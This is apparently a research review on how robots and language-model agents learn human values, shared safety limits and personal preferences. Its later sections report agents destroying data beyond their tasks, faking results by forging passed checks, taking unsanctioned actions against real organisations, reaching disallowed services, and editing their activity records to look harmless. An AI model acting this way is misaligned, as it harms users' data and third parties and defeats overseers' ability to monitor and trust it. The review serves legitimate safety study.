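People who want different things from a robot may still agree on what it must not do. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to learn these shared limits from comparisons by many users and apply them to new tasks. They model each user's reward as a personal part plus a large shared penalty, K, for unsafe actions.

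Lin and Brown prove that every user prefers any safe sequence of actions to any unsafe one when the penalty K is more than twice the number of steps times the largest personal reward per step. With 100 steps and a personal reward of at most 1 point per step, that means a K above 200, so that one unsafe step outweighs everything else. A single reward model that learns from unlimited comparisons will then also rank safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, but it will learn personal wishes too, especially those of the users who supplied the most data.

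Lin and Brown therefore sort the comparisons by inferred type of user and learn a set of skills, each suited to one type. For a new task, a second policy chooses a skill at every step and learns only from that task's reward. Because all the skills avoid what the users consider unsafe, combinations of them should mostly avoid it too.

The table gives averages for new tasks in six simulated environments, where virtual bodies had to reach places or move at set speeds without entering forbidden areas or breaking speed limits. Safety violations are relative to an agent that ignores safety, and task scores are relative to one that knows the safety rule.

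| Method | Safety violations | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.00 | 1.46 |
| Task reward and a single crowd reward, weighted equally | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Skills learned through a reward model | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| Skills learned directly from comparisons | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| Known safety rule | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The two skill-based methods did worse than their averages in the environment where the agent had to reach a target, with 17% and 7% as many violations as the agent that ignored safety. Combining the rewards worked less well than using skills, mainly because it lowered the task score. It was also sensitive to how much weight the crowd reward received. When one group of users supplied ten times as much data as the others, the skill-based methods' results barely changed, while the combined reward did clearly worse.

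These figures measure the finished policies. They don't include harm during learning, because the agents learned from stored data without acting in the environment. To get that data, Lin and Brown first trained other agents without any safety reward and recorded what they did. In a real house, someone would have to find such records of unsafe behaviour or let a robot produce them.

A program also generated the users' comparisons from reward functions that contained the shared rule, so the tests can't show whether real people agree this closely about harm. Lin and Brown did add errors by reversing some answers at random. As the share of wrong answers grew, the agents violated the safety rule more often, but their task scores hardly changed, so an owner who could see only how well the robot did its job wouldn't have noticed the added violations.

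## Experiments with human judgements: similar concepts, fewer harmful choices

In most of the simulated experiments, a program generated the human's answers from a reward function the researchers had written. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths used ratings from real people in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023). They also varied the learner's starting representation, and measured how fast it learned and how many harmful choices it made while learning.

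In their example, a robot assistant steals some candy and its owner penalises it. She wants it to infer that it shouldn't hurt people either, before it has hurt anyone. It can infer this only if its representation places stealing candy close to other acts she considers harmful. If it sorts actions by the objects involved, the penalty may teach it only to avoid candy.

### How a table of similarities produces a prediction

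Wynn and colleagues give each learner a fixed table of the similarity between every pair of actions. The learner learns an action's score by taking it, and uses the table to estimate the scores of actions it hasn't tried. The table serves the same purpose as the distance measure in local generalization, the assumption that a mentor's answers also apply to similar situations.

Suppose similarities run from 0 for unrelated actions to 1 for identical ones, and a score of 0 is neutral. After a single observation, the most basic version of the method predicts

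score of the new action = similarity × score of the observed action

The robot can learn from a single penalty that similar acts are bad, but not that some of them are much worse. If stealing candy scored −1 and its similarity to hitting someone is 0.6, the robot predicts −0.6 for hitting someone, which is enough to make it choose a neutral action instead. But it now rates hitting someone as less bad than stealing candy, so it would hit someone if those were its only two options.

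For two observed actions with scores y₁ and y₂, the prediction in a simple case is

c(y₁ + y₂)/(1 + s)

Here c is the similarity of the new action to each of the observed ones, and s is the similarity between those two. Suppose the robot has also scored −1 for taking a coin from a shop, with s at 0.5 and c at 0.6. It then predicts −0.8 for the new action. If its value for c is too low by 0.3, the prediction rises to −0.4. An error of the same size in s changes the prediction by at most 0.2. Wynn and colleagues also find, with more actions, that errors in the similarity between observed and new actions matter most, because those similarities determine how much of the learned score carries over. The similarity between observed actions only corrects for how far they repeat the same information.

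### Simulated moral scores

Wynn and colleagues first tested this on 50 imaginary actions with moral scores between −3 and 3. At each step, the learner chose one of ten randomly selected actions and received that action's score, with some noise. A run ended once the learner had picked the best available action five times in a row.

Wynn and colleagues calculated the "perfect" table of similarities from the true scores. To make worse tables, they replaced the scores of up to 50 actions with random numbers and recalculated the similarities. They measured how human-like each table was by its rank correlation with the perfect one. Rank correlation compares only the order of the entries and ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means the order is the same.

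Over more than 2,300 runs with three standard learning methods, learners with more human-like tables did less harm and finished sooner. The entries below are rank correlations with human-likeness.

| Learning method | Immoral actions | Steps until the run ended | Different actions tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector regression | −0.80 | −0.74 | −0.77 |
| Kernel regression | −0.75 | −0.72 | −0.75 |
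| Gaussian process regression | −0.70 | −0.61 | −0.66 |

Learning speed and safety improved together, unlike in Frye and Feige's grid, where two agents needed about the same number of answers but one died far more often. We think this is because Wynn and colleagues' learner gets all its information by acting, so a shorter learning period leaves fewer chances to do harm.

Learners whose table fell below a certain level of human-likeness did worse than a standard method that has no table and learns about every action separately.

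These simulations have a weakness, because the perfect table partly contains the answer. If the table records how far apart the moral scores are, it already places all 50 actions in order along a line. The learner then only has to find out which end is good and where zero lies.

### Ratings from real people

For the second experiment, Wynn and colleagues adapted 50 short descriptions of actions from ETHICS, a public data set of moral judgements. The descriptions include "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" and "Pay for a nice cup of coffee at the local cafe". Two hundred people rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten values, such as morality, honesty and loyalty, with 20 people assigned to each value. Another 200 people rated how similar the actions were, which gave more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs.

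Sixteen of the learners' own tables came from embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that can be compared. Four more came from GPT models, which rated how related two actions were. The 20 tables had rank correlations with the human table of between 0.06 and 0.40, so none was very human-like.

Each learner spent 1,000 steps on 25 of the actions and received a rating after every choice. It then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. An action counted as bad if people had rated it below 50. The table shows rank correlations between human-likeness and the number of bad actions chosen, so a negative number means that learners with more human-like tables tended to choose fewer bad actions.

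| Value | While learning | With new actions |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | +0.14 | −0.69 |
| Social status | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| Popularity | −0.20 | −0.58 |
| Compassion | +0.13 | −0.56 |
| Loyalty | +0.10 | −0.56 |
| Integrity | +0.22 | −0.51 |
| Fairness | −0.18 | −0.34 |
| Honesty | −0.12 | −0.29 |
| Enjoyability | −0.15 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | −0.17 | +0.22 |

With new actions, human-like tables helped for every value except difficulty. Wynn and colleagues suspect that people differ too much in what they find difficult for a shared table to be useful. As their theory predicted, the similarities between learned and new actions mattered most. For morality, the correlation between a table's human-likeness and bad actions was −0.77 when they counted only those similarities, and −0.49 when they counted only similarities among the 25 learned actions.

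The results during learning are much weaker than in the simulations. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, learners with more human-like tables took slightly more bad actions. Wynn and colleagues explain that these learners chose more actions rated just below 50 but far fewer rated near zero. The average rating of the chosen actions rose with human-likeness for all ten values. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since better choices among the good actions would also raise the average.

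The long learning phase may be another reason for the weak effect. In 1,000 steps, a learner can try each of 25 actions 40 times, so its own experience soon matters more than the table. For new actions, it can rely only on the table.

A control test gives some idea of how much harm a good similarity table prevents, which correlations don't show. A learner that used people's similarity ratings took 38 immoral actions in 1,000 steps while learning, and 18 with new actions. A learner whose table compared the lengths of the descriptions took 594 while learning and 438 with new actions. When the reward was the length of the description, the length table led to fewer bad actions during learning, 31 against 72 with the human ratings. Human-like similarities therefore help with learning human values, but not with every task.

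With new actions, even the learner that used people's own table chose something below the midpoint of the compassion scale 410 times in 1,000.

### Which objections the human data answer

The second experiment largely answers the objection that the table contained the answer. People were asked how similar the actions were, and the embedding models worked from the descriptions alone. Some people may still have been thinking about right and wrong when they compared two thefts, but a human-like table would include such associations anyway.

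The models with more human-like tables may have performed better for some unrelated reason. To test this, Wynn and colleagues gradually mixed the human table into the models' tables. Every model's performance improved, which suggests that the similarities themselves made the difference.

Another objection is that the learner received a numerical rating for each action, whereas a robot in a living room only sees what its owner does. With the small amount of noise in these experiments, one rating on a scale of 0 to 100 carries about 4.6 bits of information (our calculation), while a choice between two options carries at most one. A learner that relies on observed choices would probably need many more observations.

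The raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States, and the learners received ratings averaged over 20 of them. Wynn and colleagues present the task as a model of personalisation, but no learner had to adapt to an individual. The 50 actions also include refusing to pay a taxi driver and stomping on vegetables, but no violence, so the experiments did not test whether results for acts like stealing candy extend to hurting someone. No action changed what the learner could do next, so no mistake was permanent.

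### Language models on the same task

Wynn and colleagues also gave the morality task to nine language models from 2023 and 2024, including versions of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. Each model received a list of its earlier actions and their rewards and had to pick one of ten numbered options. Most took fewer than one immoral action on average, and the worst averaged 2.9.

The more human-like models tended to take fewer immoral actions, but the rank correlation was only −0.16. Wynn and colleagues interpret the weak correlation as a ceiling effect. Developers had presumably trained these models so extensively to follow human preferences that the task was too easy to reveal differences between them.

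The models' initial goal structure already contained most of what the ratings could teach them. Some may even have been trained on the original ETHICS scenarios. The test therefore doesn't show how quickly a language model would learn values that differ from those it was trained on, which is the harder case for personalisation.

### When the person sees the situation differently

A robot with human-like concepts can still misread its owner if it assumes that she notices everything that it notices. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she could reach through an unlocked building, but she doesn't realise this and goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows about this route will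 conclude that she prefers fast food.

Rane and colleagues compare a learner that infers how the person sees the situation with one that assumes she sees it as it is. On the true task, their results can differ by at most

γR/(1 − γ)² × d

where R is the largest reward per step, γ is the discount factor, and d measures how far her idea of what her actions do departs from the truth, on a scale from 0 to 2. If R is 1 and γ is 0.9, one door that she wrongly believes to be locked makes d equal to 2 and the limit 180 points. But no two policies can differ by more than 20 points in such a task, so the limit is informative only when d is below about 0.22. It allows for severe errors without showing that they happen.

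A learner can reduce these errors by inferring the person's view and her values together. Suppose the owner's drawer is open one day and she puts a letter in it. On two other days the drawer is shut but unlocked, and she leaves her letters on the table. Suppose also that she follows the Boltzmann model with a preference of two points, and that the robot starts with even odds on which place she prefers. If the robot assumes she knows the drawer is unlocked, it becomes 88% sure that she prefers the table.

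A second robot assigns a 50% chance to her thinking that a shut drawer is locked. If she does, she would have seen the table as her only option on two of the days, so her using it then reveals nothing about her preference. After the same three letters, this robot is 81% sure that she prefers the drawer.

Rane and colleagues tested both kinds of learner on simulated people who walked through three small mazes to a pink or a yellow goal. Some walkers didn't notice that certain squares were passages. In the hardest case, a walker preferred the pink goal but reached it in only one maze, because the other two required a passage she hadn't noticed. The learner that modelled her view inferred the right preference, while the other confidently inferred the wrong one. When the walkers did notice the passages, both learners performed equally well.

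If the pink goal had been out of her reach in all three mazes, she would have gone to the yellow one regardless of which she preferred. By inferring her view, the robot would then have become less confident in the wrong answer, but it wouldn't have learned the right one.

One hundred people then watched the same walks and judged what each walker preferred and whether she had noticed the passages. In the hardest case, 70% identified her preference correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. Their answers correlated more closely with those of the learner that modelled the walker's view (0.97) than with the other learner's (0.76), but each correlation is based on only four cases. The instructions told participants that walkers might overlook the passages, so the study shows that people can take this into account when prompted, but not how often they would think of it themselves.

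A robot would also need a list of things its owner might overlook. Rane and colleagues wrote theirs by hand for one type of passage, and they acknowledge that this wouldn't work in real settings, which have far more features.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) later argued more generally, in *Concept Alignment*, that people and AI systems must share concepts before anyone can align their values. We think the experiments by Wynn and colleagues support a weaker claim. Their baseline learner had no table of similarities and could still learn which actions people approved of, but only by trying them one by one. Whether shared concepts are necessary therefore depends on how much harm is acceptable during learning.

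### Shared meanings and personal weights

People who agree on what honesty or comfort means can still differ in how much they care about it. A learner could therefore learn the meanings from many people, and then learn from each new person only how much weight they give each value. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) divide the problem this way in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

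In their example, a driver gives saving time twice the weight of saving fuel. A route through the city scores −1.8 for time and −2.0 for fuel, and a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway, so she takes the motorway even though it is slower. A robot that considered only which value this one choice favoured would wrongly conclude that she cares more about saving fuel than saving time.

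The system learns what a value means by comparing pairs of action sequences and receiving a number for how much better one of them serves that value. If the meaning is a weighted sum of p features, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen sequences are enough in the best case. A simulation based on Shanghai's road network had three features, so the best case would need only four sequences. The researchers used 7,000 comparisons for each value because in practice nobody knows which sequences to choose or whether the meaning is a weighted sum. In a firefighting simulation, they used 10,000. The learned meanings ranked random pairs of sequences correctly 100% of the time in the road simulation and at least 98.7% of the time in the firefighting simulation.

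The second step recovered the simulated firefighters' weights almost exactly. On the roads, it gave one driver a weight of 0.15 for sustainability, although her true weight was zero. Routes that save fuel also tend to save time there, so different weights led to the same routes. The error made little difference on those roads, but it could matter if she bought an electric car and the two values no longer favoured the same routes.

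The researchers inferred these weights from each simulated person's complete policy, so the results don't show how many trips a robot would have to watch. The researchers also assume everyone shares the same meanings, which they say may not hold in multicultural societies.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) sorts people into groups with similar weights and applies the method to real data on choices between train journeys. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of grouping for reinforcement learning. With eight groups, a robot could in principle place a newcomer after three yes-or-no answers. It would then treat her as a typical member of her group, so using fewer groups would require fewer questions but fit each person less well.

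### A few examples from each new user

Developers of language models have a similar problem, because no single user will compare thousands of answers. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, represent each user's reward function as a weighted combination of several shared ones. In training, they aim for starting weights that can be adjusted slightly using a few of a user's comparisons and then predict her other choices well. They give extra influence to users whose preferences are hard to learn, because starting weights that are best on average could work badly for people with unusual preferences. They report that this method predicts new users' choices better than earlier methods.

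This resembles the pretrained reward models in robotics, except that the large body of earlier examples comes from other people instead of other tasks.

The number of examples needed also depends on how preferences are represented. *FaST* (2025) describes answers by their features and learns how much weight each user gives to each feature. On a data set with eight users, it kept its accuracy with as few as 16 examples. Language models given all of a user's training examples in the prompt did little better than chance. *PersRM-R1* (2025) found that several existing reward models, which give each answer a single score, predicted personal preferences correctly less than 70% of the time. Additional examples from the user improved every model in its tests.

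With so few examples, a learner should also track its uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers a probability distribution over a new user's weights instead of a single estimate. An assistant could use this distribution to decide when to ask the user.

Some of these tests make the problem easier than it would be with real users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) reports results on three benchmarks, all with constructed or simulated users. One of them, PersonalLLM, creates users by combining existing reward models in different proportions. This gives an advantage to a learner that assumes weighted combinations, because the users were made in a similar way. The uncertainty-aware method was also tested on PersonalLLM, along with two other benchmarks.

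These studies mainly measure how often a model predicts which of two answers a user prefers, counting every comparison equally. An assistant that predicts a user's preference correctly in 19 of 20 pairs of recipes scores 95%, even if its one mistake is to favour a recipe containing nuts the user is allergic to.

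## Observation of language-model agents: what they already know and what they still get wrong

Unlike the robot in the living room, which knew almost nothing about people when it started, a language model has been trained on more text about what people value than anyone could read in a lifetime. Most of the models that Wynn and colleagues tested made hardly any immoral choices. Such a model can drive an agent, a program in which the model picks an action, such as a computer command, receives the result and picks the next action. If the owner tells this kind of agent to clear the table, it shouldn't need to see four letters before learning that people keep them.

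The agent also has to know what this owner permits here. She may want last year's letters kept and this week's thrown away, and the agent can't learn that from text about people in general. In the Bayesian count, reading more such text adds zero nats of information about what she permits. An agent that knows both what people value and what she permits may still fail to act on that knowledge. When an agent does harm, we have to ask whether it lacked general knowledge, lacked a fact about this user, or had both and didn't use them.

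### Requests that leave the limits unstated

In an example from *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026), a user asks an agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't say by how much. A small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, first tried to enter the change without reading any of the patient's records. When that failed, it looked up the current dose, 1,000 mg twice a day, guessed that the new one should be 1,500 mg, and overwrote the existing order.

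The request comes from ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. In another task, the user asks the agent to free as much disk space as possible and assumes it will keep important files. In a third, the user asks for a fire crew, and refusing could be the most dangerous response. One language model simulates the tools. Another scores each finished run for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3, using a list of risks that the agent isn't given.

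Plaut tested 19 open-weight models, and all of them typically acted at the first opportunity instead of finding out what they needed to know. One evaluator gave them average safety scores between 1.2 and 1.8. GPT-5, a proprietary model from 2025, averaged 2.6 and was only slightly less helpful than the most helpful open-weight models. The tendency to act too early therefore varies between language models.

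Plaut then trained four of the open-weight models further, on pairs of runs in which one had scored much higher for safety than the other. The model that had guessed the dose now asked the user for it. The training had changed its default behaviour when a fact was missing, which is part of its initial goal structure. The model couldn't have learned the right dose from the training, because only the user or the patient's doctor knew it. Plaut tested the models only on tasks he had left out of the training, so the habit they had learned was fairly general.

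He expected further training for helpfulness to destroy this habit, as earlier studies of chatbots had suggested. To measure how much survived, he compared three versions of each model:

share kept = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

On average, 84% of the gain in safety survived later helpfulness training. For example, if safety training alone gave a safety score of 2.5 and helpfulness training alone gave 1.5, a model trained for safety and then helpfulness would score 2.34. In the reverse order, safety training removed nearly all of the earlier gain in helpfulness. Unlike the models that kept most of their gain in safety, the agents that Saunders and colleagues trained to play Pong gradually forgot which actions to avoid.

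The safer models were less helpful. Across the versions Plaut trained, a linear fit between the loss of helpfulness and the gain in safety accounted for 77% of the variation. The way evaluators scored different kinds of behaviour may partly explain this relationship.

| What the agent does | Typical safety score | Typical helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 3 | 0 |
| Completes the task directly but unsafely | 0–1 | 3 |
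| Points out what is missing and offers clear options | 3 | 2 |
| Looks up what it needs, then acts | 3 | 3 |

Guessing the dose scores higher on helpfulness than asking about it, so training on helpfulness alone favours guessing. An agent that weighed the expected harm against the inconvenience of asking, as in the stack-of-papers example, would ask. The behaviour in the last row scores best on both measures, and the training data included examples of it. Even so, none of the trained models adopted it consistently, even when Plaut rewarded safety and helpfulness together.

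The experiment covers one benchmark, one training method and four small models, with at most 14 billion parameters each. Plaut also hasn't ruled out that safety persisted because his helpfulness training was weak.

### Harm in runs that pass the test

Most tests of agents check only whether the agent finished the task. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined what agents did along the way in 2,518 runs: 1,851 on tasks in a computer terminal, 565 on software repairs and 102 on analyses of biological data. In one run, an agent that was building a project ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long experiment, and weeks of computation were lost, but the run still counted as solved.

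To find such cases, Rahman and colleagues scanned every run for keywords that might indicate an unsafe action. They then had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each flagged run in full and judge whether the action was unsafe, whether the task required it, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether the agent had acknowledged the risk.

This judge flagged 65 unsafe actions. It rated all of them unnecessary for the task and 75% irreversible, and in 97% of cases it found no sign that the agent had acknowledged any risk. The agents overwrote files 19 times, deleted data 17 times and destroyed databases 13 times. Most of the remaining cases involved shutting down programs or interfering with the system. Overall, there was about one unsafe action for every 39 runs, so an agent that did ten such tasks a day would take one roughly every four days (our calculation).

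The count of unsafe actions depends heavily on which model judges the runs. Rahman and colleagues repeated the audit with a second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Of roughly 1,150 solved runs, one judge flagged 3 as containing an irreversible, destructive action and the other flagged 14 (0.3% and 1.2%, by our calculation). The two judges' results matched much better on what the unsafe actions were like than on how many there were. But both judges are Google models, so they may miss the same things.

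The count may also omit some harmful actions. Rahman and colleagues say that a simple search for text patterns would have missed 77% of the flagged actions. This seems inconsistent with a method that starts with a keyword scan, since the judge can't assess an action that the scan doesn't pick out. Also, nearly all the runs came from models released in 2025, so newer agents may behave better or worse.

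The written record can't always show whether the agents knew these actions were harmful. The judge looked for an acknowledgement of harm, but a model may recognise a risk without mentioning it, and runs made with OpenHands, one of the agent programs, contain no written reasoning. The timing of the actions is more informative. Many came late in long runs, when the agent was running short of room for its working text and cleared files to keep going. A model's knowledge of what people value doesn't change between the fifth step and the hundredth, so we think the timing suggests that the agents failed to use that knowledge, although an agent near the end of a long run also has more files to delete.

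The audit can't show whether any agent ignored a particular user's wishes, because the tasks came from benchmarks and had no real owner. The judge had to decide what an owner would have objected to.

Agents get little feedback about harms such as deleting a file that the user wanted to keep, because no test fails when this happens. In software repair, agents failed to notice their first mistake in 76% of cases, yet they still solved 72% of those tasks because a failing test or an error message led them to correct it. In terminal tasks, where such feedback was scarcer, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%. Human annotators had separately marked every step of the software and terminal runs as correct or incorrect for the task, and 54% of the unsafe actions were steps they had marked as correct. A developer who trained an agent on those labels would reward it for those unsafe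 actions.

Rahman and colleagues also found agents that faked their results, for example by writing a placeholder solution or forging a passed check. This happened most often in open-ended scientific tasks, where nothing checked the result automatically.

### How many corrections one preference takes

The agent that Amin and colleagues describe needs only one correction for a recurring task, but language-model agents often forget a correction when the session ends. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) measured how long a correction lasts with and without a method they call Self-Direction.

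After a failure, the agent reviews the record of what it did and writes up to 24 short examples of what to do instead. It then uses these examples to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights about 0.02% of the model's size, while the model's own weights stay fixed. If the agent later fails at a similar task, the program loads the adapter trained for the task most like the new one, and the agent tries again.

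The test used 185 tasks that an agent had already failed, including web research, terminal work, and office jobs with simulated email and calendars. The agent faced each task three more times, with up to two full attempts each time. A comparison agent also got two attempts but stored no lessons.

| Of 185 earlier mistakes | Plain retrying | Self-Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired at the first encounter | 42 | 52 |
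| Still repaired at the second | 22 (52.4%) | 40 (76.9%) |
| Still repaired at the third | 18 (42.9%) | 35 (67.3%) |

The percentages are shares of the repairs in the first row. We worked out the counts from the percentages that Kansal and colleagues published.

Self-Direction solved 18.9% of the tasks at all three encounters, about twice the 9.7% for plain retrying. But 133 of the 185 mistakes remained after the first encounter with Self-Direction, and one in three repairs had failed by the third encounter. Luck accounts for some of the lasting repairs, because 18 lasted without any stored lesson. On the terminal tasks, the advantage had almost disappeared by the third encounter, with seven lasting repairs against six for plain retrying.

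If preferences behaved like these tasks, one correction per preference would often not be enough. Suppose a user corrects an agent on ten preferences and every correction works at first. On the next occasion, the agent would breach about two of them with Self-Direction and nearly five without it. By the occasion after that, it would have breached about three with Self-Direction and nearly six without it.

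Real preferences may be easier to learn than the lessons in this experiment. The agent had to work out for itself why it had failed, whereas a user can say "never delete anything in this folder". Obeying that rule takes no special skill, while some of the failed tasks may have been too hard for the model. The user can also put the rule in a file that the agent reads at the start of every session. Kansal and colleagues found that a file of accumulated lessons worked less well than adapters, but those lessons were about how to solve difficult tasks.

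In other respects, preferences are harder to learn. A benchmark reports every failure, but a user has to notice that a file is missing before she can complain. The same preference also comes up in requests that look different, while the tasks in this test were repeated unchanged. Lessons did partly carry over to new tasks. Adapters trained on easy research questions raised success on 86 harder ones from 40.7% to 51.2%, whereas a second try without any lesson raised it only to 43%. But an adapter that didn't fit the task made the agent perform worse than it did without one.

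A bigger problem for preventing harm is that, in normal use, the agent first attempts every task without an adapter and loads one only after it has failed. Kansal and colleagues chose this order to protect the abilities the model already has, and it makes sense if a failed attempt only wastes time. But if the failure is a deleted file, the agent loads the adapter too late to save it, and the same will happen the next time. To prevent this, a stored preference would have to be active from the first action.

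### Incidents in training and testing

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran several models on a difficult cybersecurity task, 122 times in total. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, so the total isn't a reliable measure of how often agents act this way. AISI had also given the agents open internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters, which isn't how the public uses these models.

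On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training reached an outside service that its task didn't allow it to use. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But an automatic stop failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October. Since July it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

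Some of these cases look harmless unless you know what the agent was allowed to do. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that found information freely available from a US agency and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Sharing public information breaks no general moral rule, but these agents went beyond their instructions by doing so.

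These incidents show that agents can do harm, or try to, while developers are still training and testing them. Several explanations fit, so the incidents don't show that the agents had seen too few examples of what people want. OpenAI says in its account of the AISI runs that the agents were meant to attack only a simulated network, but that nobody had explicitly told them how they could use the internet. AISI admits it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. The testers had therefore relied on the models to infer a limit specific to this test from their general knowledge.

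Training may also have taught agents to cross limits. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covers OpenAI's investigation of an earlier incident in which its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI found that models in training had sometimes received rewards after using methods their developers hadn't intended. More training of that kind would make the behaviour more common.

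| Possible cause | Evidence | What would help if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had stated the limit | AISI and OpenAI both say so about the July runs | State the limit |
| The task seemed impossible within the rules | Some of AISI's prompts were faulty, but agents also crossed limits in runs with complete instructions | Check that the task can be solved |
| Training had rewarded unintended methods | OpenAI's investigation, as Axios reports it | Change what training rewards |
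| The agent took real people for part of the test | AISI's analysis so far is mixed | Make clear to the agent what is real |
| Too little stood in the agent's way | Open internet access, disabled filters and no live monitoring in AISI's runs | Barriers and live monitoring |
| Too few examples of what people permit | None directly | More examples |

Several of these causes may have acted together. For example, weak barriers explain why an agent could cross a limit, but not why it tried to.

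AISI's report describes an agent that edited the record of its earlier activity to make it look harmless after someone publicly challenged its work. This counts against simple ignorance, because an agent with no idea that people would object would have had no reason to do it. The agent may still have believed that those people were part of a fictional exercise. To find out whether a shortage of examples contributed, researchers would have to give the same model the same task repeatedly, vary only the number of examples of permitted and forbidden behaviour it had seen, and count how often it crossed the limit.
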